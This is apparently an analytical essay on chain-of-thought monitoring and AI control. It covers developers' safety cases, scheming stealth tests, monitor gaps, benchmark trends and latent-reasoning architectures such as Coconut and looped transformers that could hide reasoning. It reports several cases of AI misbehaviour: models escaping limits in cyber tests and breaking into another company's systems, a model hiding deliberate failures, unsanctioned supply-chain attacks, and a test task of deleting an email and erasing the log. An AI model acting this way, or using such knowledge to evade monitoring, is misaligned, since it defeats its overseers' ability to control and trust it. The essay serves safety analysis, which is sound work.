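In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had greatly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. It was less certain in the private version it showed METR. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private central estimate was just under 2, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low but that the overall figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but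 thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR made its own estimate after more than eleven weeks inside Anthropic, comparing the company's progress on a combined index of benchmarks before and after October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress was 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. Outsiders can't check this properly because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits, at Anthropic's request, most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

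Five days after METR published these findings, Anthropic stated in an amended S-1, the document a company files in the United States before it sells shares to the public, that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, rather than on what it had observed from current models. Its policy allows this because the threshold covers expected as well as observed acceleration. The inability argument for AI research therefore failed because of a forecast, before Anthropic was willing to say that any existing model had the capability.

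OpenAI still made an inability claim in this area in September. Astra fixed 32 of 41 real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to solve, which was below the company's threshold for High. The two companies' verdicts are hard to compare because Anthropic's threshold concerns how fast a whole company is advancing, which depends on its staff and computers as well as its models, while OpenAI's evidence is one model's score on a set of tasks.

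### Scheming

A model is scheming if it pursues goals that conflict with its developer's and hides that it is doing so. In 2025, Google DeepMind made an explicit inability case about scheming. Its researchers reasoned that a schemer would need both stealth (the ability to get around oversight unnoticed) and situational awareness (the ability to understand its own circumstances well enough to exploit them).

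In one stealth test, the model acted as a personal assistant with the secret task of making its user miss an important meeting. It had to read a reminder email, reply to it, delete it, and then remove the deletion from a log. Models read the email and sometimes deleted it, but they almost never replied to it or edited the log. People who attempted the task always completed the first three steps and often remembered to edit the log. The best models available in May 2025 passed 2 of the 5 stealth tests and 2 of the 11 situational awareness tests. Google DeepMind concluded that these models could not cause severe harm through scheming, even if they tried, provided that companies checked their work about as carefully as they check an employee's.

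One reader objected that passing any stealth test should have defeated the case, since a schemer needs only a few of the many weaknesses in a real company. The objection has some force, but the models succeeded on fairly simple tasks and did badly when they had to plan over several steps. The assumption about oversight seems more fragile, because companies may check an AI agent's work less carefully once it produces more than their staff can read.

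Google DeepMind called inability an "early-game strategy" and chain-of-thought (CoT) monitoring a potential "mid-game" one, to be used once the inability case no longer held. It expected CoT monitoring to become less reliable in turn as models learned to plan without writing out their reasoning. It didn't set a date for the switch, but committed to testing new models as they appeared.

The results from May 2025 can't support a claim about the leading models of late 2026. Astra can hide deliberate failures when told to, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an incident in which its models, during internal cyber tests, escaped their intended limits and broke into another company's systems without being told to target it. Neither fact shows that a model could sustain a long secret plan against its developer. OpenAI tested something close to this by asking Astra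 to secretly solve hard maths problems while it worked on software, and a monitor caught it every time. The general claim that models are too weak to scheme is now hard to defend, but there is still some support for the narrower claim that they can't scheme without revealing long reasoning.

### Helping an attacker and attacking the developer

A developer who claims inability may mean that the model can't give a malicious user enough help to cause a catastrophe, or that it can't cause one against the developer's wishes. OpenAI's plans for Astra deal with these two claims separately, as misuse and misalignment.

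Inability claims about misuse will usually fail before those about misalignment. A malicious user already has the goal and may have money, equipment and some of the skills, so the model only has to supply what is missing. A misaligned model would have to do nearly everything itself without the developer noticing. This fits the order of events, since the biology thresholds crossed in 2025 were about helping people. In cybersecurity, the two claims can fail close together, because a model that can break into hardened systems for a criminal has most of the technical skill it would need to escape its developer's systems.

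CoT monitoring is mainly useful against misalignment. When a user asks for help with a weapon, the bad intention is the user's, and the dangerous information has to appear in the answer to be useful, so a filter can catch it there. Reading the CoT may help identify a disguised request, but the developer doesn't depend on it. If the bad intention is the model's own, the CoT may be the only place where it is visible.

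For this reason, the biology dates are weak evidence of when the period that matters for CoT monitoring began. The cyber finding of August 2026 is a better candidate for its start. OpenAI required safeguards even for use within the company, where it had to consider what the model might do without any malicious user. One of those safeguards was universal CoT monitoring.

### What developers use in place of inability

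OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra calls alignment the company's "primary lever" against misaligned behaviour and treats monitoring as an additional layer. This amounts to a trustworthiness argument backed by a control argument. To support the trustworthiness argument, OpenAI reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But AISI reported on 28 September that, in its own simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The results may differ because the tests put Astra in different situations, but a trustworthiness argument has to hold in all of them.

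The control argument also has gaps. OpenAI's monitor reads the CoT together with the model's actions and can pause or end a conversation, but it runs alongside the model, so it may react after the harm has happened. It doesn't cover one of the interfaces software developers use to access Astra. OpenAI also found that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol.

OpenAI tries to prevent misuse by training the model to refuse harmful requests, using automated filters, and reserving the most sensitive cyber and biological help for vetted users. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for Sol. These measures don't address misalignment, since a model acting on its own wouldn't be responding to a user's harmful request.

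Anthropic switched from an inability argument to a control argument when it released Opus 4. Filters scan users' prompts and the model's responses, and block a narrow class of information about weapons. More than 100 security measures protect the model's weights. One limits how fast data can leave the company's servers, so anyone copying a file as large as the weights would need a long time and be easier to catch. Anthropic designed this limit mainly to prevent theft, but it would also slow a model trying to copy itself off the servers.

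Of the three companies, Google DeepMind gave CoT monitoring the most prominent role in its published plan, though it recommended investing in other controls too. If reasoning became unreadable, Google DeepMind's plan would lose its main safeguard and OpenAI's would lose an additional one. OpenAI would lose more if its alignment tests also depend on what the model writes in its CoT.

### What would end the period

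The period would end once developers could justify trusting a powerful model without reading its reasoning, but by December 2026 they still couldn't. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, states that alignment is not solved and that developers can't guarantee how their systems will behave. Meanwhile, monitoring is getting harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties monitoring depends on were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

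OpenAI has called for ways of checking alignment that go beyond the CoT, and it already uses activation classifiers, which don't need readable text. They check the model's internal numbers for patterns that suggest harmful content is coming, then pause the answer while another system reviews it. This is useful against misuse because OpenAI can train the classifiers on examples of it. Nobody has a comparable set of confirmed examples of powerful models scheming, so it is much less clear how to build a classifier for that.

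For cyberattacks, developers might recover part of the inability argument by making the targets more secure. OpenAI says we are in a "defender's window", when AI can help people find and fix flaws before attackers use them. If enough important systems became as secure as the ones Astra failed to break, a model with Astra's skills would be less dangerous. But the next model might break them, and better software security wouldn't reduce biological risks.

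There is no good basis for predicting when the period will end. Its length in years may also be a poor measure of how much AI will change during it. If METR's estimate for Anthropic held for three more years, the company would make about six years' worth of progress at the earlier rate, and reasoning models would have to stay dominant throughout that progress.

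## How firmly do reasoning models lead today?

Reasoning models have held the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index since OpenAI released o1-mini on 12 September 2024. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculates that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since then, while the best non-reasoning models had been gaining 6 points a year. GPT-4.5, the last and strongest model on Epoch's non-reasoning list, scored 137.6 in February 2025, below the 142.7 that o1 had already reached. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026. Schulz noted that the top 16 models in October 2025 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, also all used reasoning.

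### How Epoch builds the index

No single benchmark works well for comparing a model from 2023 with one from 2026, because the older model gets almost nothing right or the newer one gets almost everything right. Epoch gets round this by combining many overlapping benchmarks. In 2026 Epoch AI was using 59 of them to score 264 models. It assumes that a model's expected score on each benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

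expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise with capability around that difficulty. Epoch estimates all three together from the results, so nobody has to decide by hand which benchmarks are hard. If D is 150 and a is 0.2, a model with a capability of 140 should score 12%, one at 150 should score 50%, and one at 160 should score 88%.

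The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI set it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. If that still held, the 25 points between GPT-4.5 and Claude Fable 5 would mean five doublings, or tasks about 32 times as long.

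Epoch requires at least four benchmark results for each model. It runs some of the tests itself, since developers may publish only their flattering results. Developers could still train for particular benchmarks, which would make their models look more capable than they are.

### Scores since August 2026

Epoch calculated the 14-point trend from data it downloaded on 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra entered the index at 166, 2 points above Claude Fable 5.1 and 4 above GPT-5.6 Sol. On 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 had tied with Astra and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon was at 166.

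Claude Fable 5.2 set a record Epoch score of 174 in November. The previous high was 169, for Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Astra's score had risen 3 points since September, partly because Epoch recalculates all scores as results come in. Epoch had also just changed its statistical method, which moved scores by about 1 point on average. Epoch's older trend line gives about 168 for Fable 5.2's release date, with a 90% range reaching about 174, so the model scored unusually high even for a reasoning model.

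Scores this high are also harder to estimate precisely. Under Epoch's formula, only an infinitely capable model would have an expected score of 100%, so Epoch has to count a perfect result as slightly lower. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, reports that how Epoch does this affects the new index. The effect matters more as benchmarks saturate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, one of the benchmarks in the index.

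### How much of the lead comes from reasoning?

The 25-point gap between GPT-4.5 and Claude Fable 5 exaggerates reasoning models' lead. For simplicity, Epoch counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so its non-reasoning list stops in February 2025. But developers kept improving models that answer quickly. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 140.6 in July 2025, and GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI's version for quick replies, scored 143.6 in May 2026. The record then was GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.7, about 18 points higher. None of the quick models came near an overall record, so Epoch's simplification doesn't undermine the claim that reasoning models have held all the records.

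Closely related models give a better idea of what reasoning adds:

| Models | Little or no reasoning | Reasoning | Difference, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 (December 2024, January 2025) | 133.1 | 139.7 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking (December 2024, January 2025) | 135.2 | 136.2 | 1 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct and Thinking (July 2025) | 139.0 | 144.8 | 6 |
| Kimi K2 and K2 Thinking (July, November 2025) | 140.6 | 146.1 | 6 |
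| GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.5 (May, April 2026) | 143.6 | 158.7 | 15 |

In three of the five pairs, the reasoning model is 6 or 7 points ahead, which is about a year of progress at the old rate. The Gemini difference is well within the margin of error. The GPT-5.5 difference is much larger, but those two models may differ in size and training as well as in how long they reason. A design with no extended reasoning would probably have to gain at least 6 points in some other way to match a reasoning model.

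### Did reasoning models speed up progress?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve on four measures of AI progress. Each curve was fitted to early data and checked against later results, and the test was repeated as each data point was added. On three of the measures, the curve that predicted best overall was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The reasoning line started with a one-off jump and then rose two to three times as fast as the other. Several other accelerating curves also predicted well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

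The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused on this setting in recent reinforcement learning. Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a change. But the three measures that did speed up mostly cover maths and programming, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. Progress on other work may have been slower. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the index.

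The timing is also a problem for the claim that reasoning models caused the acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024, five months before o1's release. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts it in February or March. The post also says that several models without a chain of thought (CoT) are on the faster trend.

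The early date may come partly from how analysts fit the data. A line that can bend but can't jump has to start climbing before a jump so that it can meet the higher scores after it. If we extend Epoch's separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, they cross in early February 2024, although the jump came with o1-mini in September. This could account for most of the gap between the dates, but it doesn't explain the models without a CoT. Epoch also notes that developers started using more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer at about the same time, so written reasoning may explain only part of the improvement.

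### What happened to earlier paradigms

Language AI has gone through four large changes since 2017. Only the first replaced the basic design of the network:

| Period | New paradigm | What it did to the old one |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to about 2019 | Transformers | Replaced recurrent networks |
| 2019 to 2020 | Scaled pretraining | Replaced most training for single tasks, but kept the transformer |
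| 2022 | Chat-tuned models | Added a stage of training to pretrained models |
| 2024 | Reasoning models | Added more reinforcement learning to pretrained models |

A recurrent network reads text one word at a time and carries its intermediate results forward as a list of numbers. Each step has to wait for the one before, so training makes poor use of chips that do many calculations at once. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, can process every word of a training text in parallel, and within a few years nearly all leading language systems used it. This change also created the limit that CoT monitoring relies on, because a recurrent network, unlike a transformer, can keep building on its internal results without writing anything down for as long as the text continues.

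OpenAI showed with GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020 that one large transformer, trained only to predict text, could do many tasks that developers had been training separate models to do. It then trained pretrained models further on human preferences to make InstructGPT, released in early 2022, and ChatGPT, released that November. Reasoning models kept the same foundation, and people still use them as chatbots. OpenAI credits Astra to its combined work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment.

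Schulz observes that plain chatbots led for only two years, from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to December 2024, and takes this as a sign that paradigms change quickly. By the same dating, reasoning models had also led for two years by December 2026. The transformer, though, has led for most of a decade.

The transformer's record is probably a better guide than the chatbot's to how long CoT monitoring will last. Chatbots lost their lead to models with an extra stage of training, and another change of that kind could leave written reasoning in place. A change in how information moves through the network could make written reasoning unnecessary, but the only such change in this history is the shift to transformers that began in 2017. That is some reason to expect written reasoning to outlast the next new training method, though the two kinds of change can happen together. A developer could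 add internal loops to an existing transformer and keep nearly everything else.

### What favours reasoning in text

More reasoning still improves results. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis reports that the model of that name scores 43 on its combined test, the Intelligence Index, at the lowest effort setting, 52 at medium, 55 at high and 57 at the maximum. The gains shrink at the upper settings, but a developer that removed extended reasoning would lose a lot of performance.

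Current training methods also suit text. DeepSeek's method, for example, adjusts the probability of each token that the model drew at random. A latent step like Coconut's involves no random draw, so it has no such probability to adjust, and developers would need to adapt the method. They would also lose a useful starting point. A pretrained model has already learned to imitate the great deal of written human reasoning on the internet, which contains no examples of reasoning in a network's activations.

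Companies have built their products around text as well. OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens a customer sends to Astra and $50 per million the model writes, and customers can choose how much effort it makes. AI agents also depend on commands, files and tool results that are mostly text. A company could still charge for computing time and let a model think in numbers between commands, but these ties to text would make switching harder.

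Investment in chips gives reasoning in text less of an advantage than it might seem to. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. This hardware favours models that do a lot of computation while answering. A model that looped internally instead of writing out its reasoning would also do this, and could use many of the same chips.

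Customers pay for every token, so developers have a reason to shorten the CoT wherever a model can manage without it. In the coding tests in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Astra scored 2 points higher than Sol with about a third as many tokens. Astra's price per token was 2.5 times Sol's, so the total cost was about the same.

### What benchmark scores leave out

A benchmark score depends only on a model's answers, so a developer could move half of a model's reasoning into internal loops without changing its place on Epoch's index, as long as the answers stayed the same. Outsiders often can't check a model's design because companies keep it secret. OpenAI hasn't disclosed even Astra's size. The newsletter Latent Space called Astra "lightly looped" at its launch, but this was commentary, not a disclosure by OpenAI. There is better evidence that Astra still writes out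 at least some of its reasoning, since OpenAI devotes a chapter of the system card to testing its chain of thought.

Some models can also work with reasoning switched on or off. Aigazine's *Epoch AI updates capability index with stronger benchmarking method* reports that Epoch uses each model's best result across all its settings. That is sensible for measuring capability, but it doesn't show how well the same model does without reasoning, and a safety case based on CoT monitoring depends on that result.

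The index would also be slow to reveal a rival. New designs usually start as small experiments, and a small model scores low even if its design would beat every other design at full scale. A company might then work on a large version for months before outsiders could test it. Two years of unbroken records are therefore strong evidence about released models but weak evidence about what companies are building now.

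## Which designs could replace reasoning in text?

A design that replaced written reasoning would also have to let a model keep building on its own intermediate results for as long as a problem requires. Some candidates do this in the network's internal numbers, some revise a whole passage at once, some do without language, and some store what they work out in their weights. They differ in which of Schulz's three properties they threaten: handling language, computing beyond a single forward pass, and leaving something that people can read or translate.

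### Continuous thought

Coconut, short for "Chain of Continuous Thought", takes the text out most directly. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, built it on GPT-2. It answers a question as follows:

1. The model reads the question as ordinary tokens, followed by a marker that opens latent mode.
2. It runs a forward pass. The last layer produces a list of numbers, which would normally determine the next token.
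3. The software doesn't pick a token. It uses the list itself as the next input to the first layer. Hao and colleagues call this list a continuous thought.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat a set number of times.
5. Another marker closes latent mode, and the model writes its answer in words.

There are no examples of latent reasoning to learn from, so the researchers started with written solutions and removed them bit by bit. The model first trained on complete solutions. The researchers then replaced the first written step with one or two continuous thoughts, then the first two steps, and so on until only the answer remained. At each stage, training maximised

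log P(remaining steps and answer | question, continuous thoughts)

This formula doesn't score the continuous thoughts themselves, so they only have to help the model predict the text that follows, not preserve the sentences they replaced. Removing those sentences gradually was essential. When the researchers trained the model to reason in continuous thoughts from the start, it did no better on school maths than a model that answered immediately.

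| Method | GSM8K (school maths) | ProsQA (logic puzzles) |
|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Continuous thoughts | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Meaningless "pause" tokens, with the same gradual training | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Immediate answer | 16.5% | 76.7% |

In ProsQA, the model has to find a path through a web of statements such as "every yumpus is a rempus", with many dead ends. Hao and colleagues argue that the score is high because a continuous thought can hold several possible next steps at once. In one puzzle, when they made the model switch to words after one continuous thought, it gave its most likely next step a probability of only 0.33. After two thoughts, it gave 0.87 to a step on a different branch. A model that reasons in text has to commit to one word at a time. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes this commitment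 as a trade-off that allows precise calculation but makes an early mistake damaging.

Pause tokens scored almost as well on ProsQA even though they carry no information from one step to the next, which undermines this explanation. Most of the gain there probably came from the gradual training. GSM8K is a better test of continuous thoughts, which beat pause tokens there by 10 points. This suggests that feeding the state back does help, but continuous thoughts scored 9 points below written reasoning.

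A Coconut model handles language and computes beyond a single forward pass, but it leaves no text to read. Some of its reasoning may be recoverable. When Hao and colleagues matched the first continuous thought in a maths problem to words, it often corresponded to an intermediate value in the calculation. But that model used only six continuous thoughts per problem, and a frontier model might use thousands. In October 2025, Schulz noted that nobody had shown Coconut could scale to the performance of leading models.

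### Recurrent depth

A developer can also keep the written tokens and add computation before each one. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, did this by running some of a network's layers repeatedly within one forward pass, a design called recurrent depth or a looped transformer. Their model, Huginn, has two layers that take in the text, four core layers that loop, and two layers that produce the next token. On each loop, the core layers receive the result of the previous loop together with the output of the first two layers. The effective depth is

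first layers + loops × core layers + last layers = 2 + 4r + 2

where r is the number of loops. With one loop, the depth is 8. With 32 loops it is 132, although the model still stores only eight layers' worth of weights.

Training this was difficult. In one failed run, the looping made the internal state the same for every word in the text. In another, the network learned not to use the result of the previous loop, so 32 loops worked no better than one. The successful run produced a model with 3.5 billion parameters (adjustable weights), trained on about 800 billion tokens. The number of loops varied at random during training, so users can choose how many to run.

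Harder tasks benefited from more loops. On a test of everyday common sense, the model was close to its best score after eight loops. On GSM8K, it solved none of the problems with one loop and about 42% with 32, under the more lenient of two marking schemes. Geiping and colleagues also trained the same network without looping, on the first 180 billion tokens. That version scored about 2% on GSM8K, while the looped model scored about 10% after the same number of tokens.

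That comparison favors looping, because running a layer again takes about as much computation as running a new one. Geiping and colleagues estimate that Huginn used nearly as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters. A larger ordinary model might have used the same computation better. The researchers describe Huginn as a proof of concept, and it trailed later ordinary models that had 7 billion parameters and much more training data.

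Huginn also wrote out its reasoning in the GSM8K test. As the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka explains, looping adds computation before each token but doesn't stop a model from writing a chain of thought. So recurrent depth alone removes none of Schulz's three properties. It does weaken the claim that the model is harmless without its chain of thought, because a single forward pass can do more. How much it weakens that claim depends on the number of loops. Huginn's 132 layers are only about 40% more than the 94 in Qwen3-235B, which doesn't loop. If a developer ran so many loops that the model no longer needed to write out its reasoning, all the reasoning would happen inside one forward pass and there would be no text to monitor.

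### What looping gains at equal cost

Looping dates from the Universal Transformer of 2018, but most of the evidence about its value is recent. Raschka describes two openly available models that use it. ByteDance's Ouro runs 48 layers four times, for an effective depth of 192. Nanbeige4.2-3B, released in July 2026, runs 22 layers twice, for an effective depth of 44. Nanbeige's developers found that a third loop helped a little but wasn't worth the extra computation.

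Small looped models can now reason quite well. In *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free*, Ruixiang Zhang (2026) improved the 2.6-billion-parameter version of Ouro without further training. The method compares the model's prediction after the last loop with its prediction after an earlier one, and favours tokens that became more likely with the extra computation. This raised Ouro's score on the 2024 AIME from 61.9% to 73.3%, about what o1 scored in September 2024.

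Whether looping is worthwhile depends on whether a developer compares models of the same size or models that use the same amount of computation to answer. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), a looped model with 1.4 billion parameters beat an ordinary model of the same size on all 12 benchmarks, including by 14 points on GSM8K. It also nearly matched an ordinary model with 3.9 billion parameters that used the same amount of computation to answer. The looped model needed less memory than the larger one, but took 1.4 times as much computation to train.

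*SMELT* (2026), by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and elsewhere, makes a fairer comparison between looped and ordinary models that have nearly the same computation per token, total number of parameters and memory for earlier tokens. Both are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small sub-networks ("experts") and uses only a few of them for each token. In one example, the looped model runs the middle six of its 12 layers twice, so each token passes through 18 layers. To offset the extra computation, the researchers narrowed the model's internal vector from 1,280 numbers to 1,056. They then increased the experts in each layer from 192 to 288 to restore the parameters lost by narrowing.

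The looped models did better at every size, up to 54 billion parameters. They needed 6.8% to 18.0% less training computation to predict text equally well, with the largest gains on computer code. By contrast, an earlier study by Schwethelm and colleagues, which *SMELT* reviews, found that looped models without experts did worse than ordinary models with the same computation. Running a block of layers r times was worth only about r^0.46 separate blocks, so two runs were worth about 1.4 blocks and four runs about 1.9.

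More loops bring smaller and smaller gains. Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, a study from Meta, express the benefit of looping as the size of the ordinary model that would predict text equally well:

effective size = N + κ₁ × N_loop × (1 − e^(−(R − 1)/κ₂))

N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, N_loop is the number in the looped layers, R is the number of loops, and κ₁ and κ₂ come from fitting the formula to results. The last bracket is zero for a single loop and approaches 1 as R grows, so looping can never add more than κ₁ × N_loop. For models without experts, Chen and colleagues fitted the formula to runs with up to eight loops, then used it to predict the results for 16. The error was less than a third as large as with a rival formula in which gains slow down but never stop. The limit is higher for models with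 many experts, because each loop can send a token to different experts.

The gains can still be useful. In the largest test by Chen and colleagues, which used more than a trillion tokens, a looped model with 1.3 billion parameters matched an ordinary one with 2.9 billion on reasoning benchmarks when both were trained with the same amount of computation, though the looped model needed more computation to answer. Raschka also reports experiments in which looping improved multi-step maths but hardly changed how many facts a model could store, so a looped model may be strong at reasoning but weak on factual knowledge.

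Researchers are trying to make models benefit from more loops. *Looping Beyond Twice* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies two reasons why mixture-of-experts models usually stop at two loops. The internal numbers vary more widely with each loop until the model becomes unstable, and the model keeps choosing the same experts, so later loops add little. The paper's design shrinks each update, supplies the original input again on every loop, and chooses the experts separately each time. *Mixture-of-Loops Transformer* (Bai, 2026) changes what passes from one loop to the next. A 3-billion-parameter model of this type, trained on 400 billion tokens, scored 2.1 points higher across ten tasks than a comparable ordinary model.

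Further loops also increase the compute needed for later stages of training, including reinforcement learning. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (Ma, 2026) reduces this compute by training the looped state to settle, so that the steps before it settles matter less. In a study of models with up to 1.6 billion parameters, this made reinforcement learning updates twice as fast.

A saving of 7% to 18% is a good reason for a company to adopt looping, but looping on this scale can't replace a long chain of thought. Running the middle half of the layers twice makes a forward pass 1.5 times as deep, while writing 2,000 tokens of reasoning can make the whole computation up to 2,000 times as deep.

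### Why latent reasoning is hard to train

Coconut's way of passing results forward could provide that much depth, but it conflicts with how developers train language models. In pretraining, the whole text is known in advance, so the input at position 500 is the 500th token, whatever the model would have predicted there. Chips can therefore process every position at once, one layer at a time, and a 30-layer model needs only 30 sequential steps for a text of any length.

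Latent reasoning removes this advantage. If the input at position 500 includes the last layer's output at position 499, the chips can't start on position 500 until they have finished 499, which had to wait for 498. *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (2026) points out that recurrent networks had the same bottleneck. Coconut's training needs one forward pass for each continuous thought, plus one for the remaining text, which is manageable for six thoughts but not for thousands.

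Recurrent depth avoids the problem. All positions can run the first loop together, then all can run the second, because no position has to wait for the final state of the one before it. For a model with 30 layers and a text of 4,096 tokens, the difference is large:

| Training method | Layers run one after another |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 30 |
| All layers looped twice | 60 |
| Latent states passed forward, approximated with three parallel passes | 90 |
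| Latent states passed forward exactly | 122,880 |

This makes looping the cheaper first step for a developer who wants more hidden computation.

The approximation in the third row comes from *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft and two universities. The model writes tokens as usual, but the software also combines each token with the last layer's output and feeds the mixture to the first layer, a method known as latent feedback. During training, the first pass over the text is ordinary. The software then combines each position's final state with the token at the next position and runs all the positions again in parallel. Each additional pass lets information travel one position further through this feedback.

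Extra passes take more compute, so Wang and colleagues used a single pass for about the first 75% of training. When they next added only two-pass training, the model became unstable as soon as the feedback ran longer than it had in training. Using three passes on 3% of the training batches fixed this. Models with 1 billion parameters, trained on up to 400 billion tokens, matched or approached ordinary models trained on about 1.5 times as much text.

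Other researchers have varied this method. *The Temporal Residual* (2026) adds latent feedback to models that have already been trained, so a developer wouldn't have to train a new model from scratch. It uses six passes in training, because models trained with fewer got worse as the approximation came closer to the exact computation used when the model generates text. *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* (2026) can insert extra latent steps between words. In *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026), each layer can draw on several of the previous token's deeper layers, rather than only the final one.

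Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) made the most careful comparison of computing requirements in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*. They trained models with 60 million to 778 million parameters, giving ordinary transformers the same total computation as the models with latent feedback. For a model of fixed size, latent feedback saved up to 48% of the computation when fresh text was plentiful, but needed 8% more in one test where it was scarce. If the size can vary, an ordinary transformer about 20% to 27% larger would do slightly better with the same training computation. Latent feedback therefore appeals mainly to companies that want a small model because it is cheaper to run for customers.

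### How much hidden reasoning does latent feedback allow?

Latent feedback returns the model's full internal states to the first layer along with the written tokens. Wang and colleagues point out that this doesn't make the computation as a whole any deeper, because the model already feeds each written token back through all its layers. But the longest chain of computation with no text in it grows from one forward pass to the whole length of the answer, which is a serious change for a monitor. The model still writes a chain of thought, but it may no longer depend on the content of that text.

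The training results suggest that current models use little of this freedom. Wang and colleagues found that the internal states hardly changed after three passes, which amount to 90 layers in sequence for a 30-layer model. If a thousand passes give nearly the same result as three, the model isn't doing anything on that text that requires a much longer hidden chain. Huang and colleagues also found that two or three passes came close to the exact result.

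Part of the reason may be that parallel training can't easily teach longer hidden chains. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) argues that to keep track of a changing situation indefinitely, a model must be trained step by step rather than on all positions at once. Reinforcement learning might remove this limit, since a model already produces its attempts one token at a time and a reward for correct answers could favour longer hidden chains. The published tests of latent feedback mostly concern pretraining, so they provide little evidence about whether reinforcement learning would help.

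At least one design gives up parallel training for part of the network. In *Recurrent Looped Transformer*, Yifan Zhang (2026) proposes a network with one section that reads text in parallel and another that carries its final state from each token to the next. After t tokens, the longest chain of hidden computation is t times the number of layers in the second section. Zhang says the design has not yet been shown to improve reasoning.

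Raschka notes that the full-bandwidth model, which uses latent feedback, wrote shorter solutions to maths problems without losing accuracy, but that this effect disappeared after the model was trained to follow instructions.

### What counts as neuralese?

Schulz needed a precise definition of neuralese to settle prediction markets. Under that definition, a model uses neuralese if its design lets some activation pass through at least part of the network any number of times in a row without being turned into a discrete symbol such as a token.

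| Design | Neuralese? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning model | No | Only tokens return to the first layer |
| Reasoning in an invented code | No | People can't read the symbols, but they are still discrete |
| Nanbeige, with two fixed loops | No | The number of loops is limited |
| Huginn | Yes | The user can run any number of loops |
| Coconut | Yes | Continuous thoughts can follow one another indefinitely |
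| Latent feedback alongside written tokens | Yes | Internal numbers also return to the first layer |
| Text diffusion that passes on only tokens | No | Every round ends in discrete symbols |

The definition depends on what a design allows, which can differ from how much reasoning it hides. A model with 500 fixed loops wouldn't count, although it could hide far more reasoning than Coconut does with six continuous thoughts. Full-bandwidth models do count, even though three passes seem to capture nearly everything they compute. This is acceptable for a prediction market, which needs a clear rule, but opaque serial depth is a more useful measure for a safety case.

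It also takes very little work to make a looped model pass hidden results from token to token, as in latent feedback. Huginn normally starts each token's loops from a random state. Geiping and colleagues found that it could instead start from the previous token's final state without retraining, and that it then needed one or two fewer loops. A developer who adopted looping to save money would therefore already have much of what this kind of latent reasoning requires.

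### Text diffusion models

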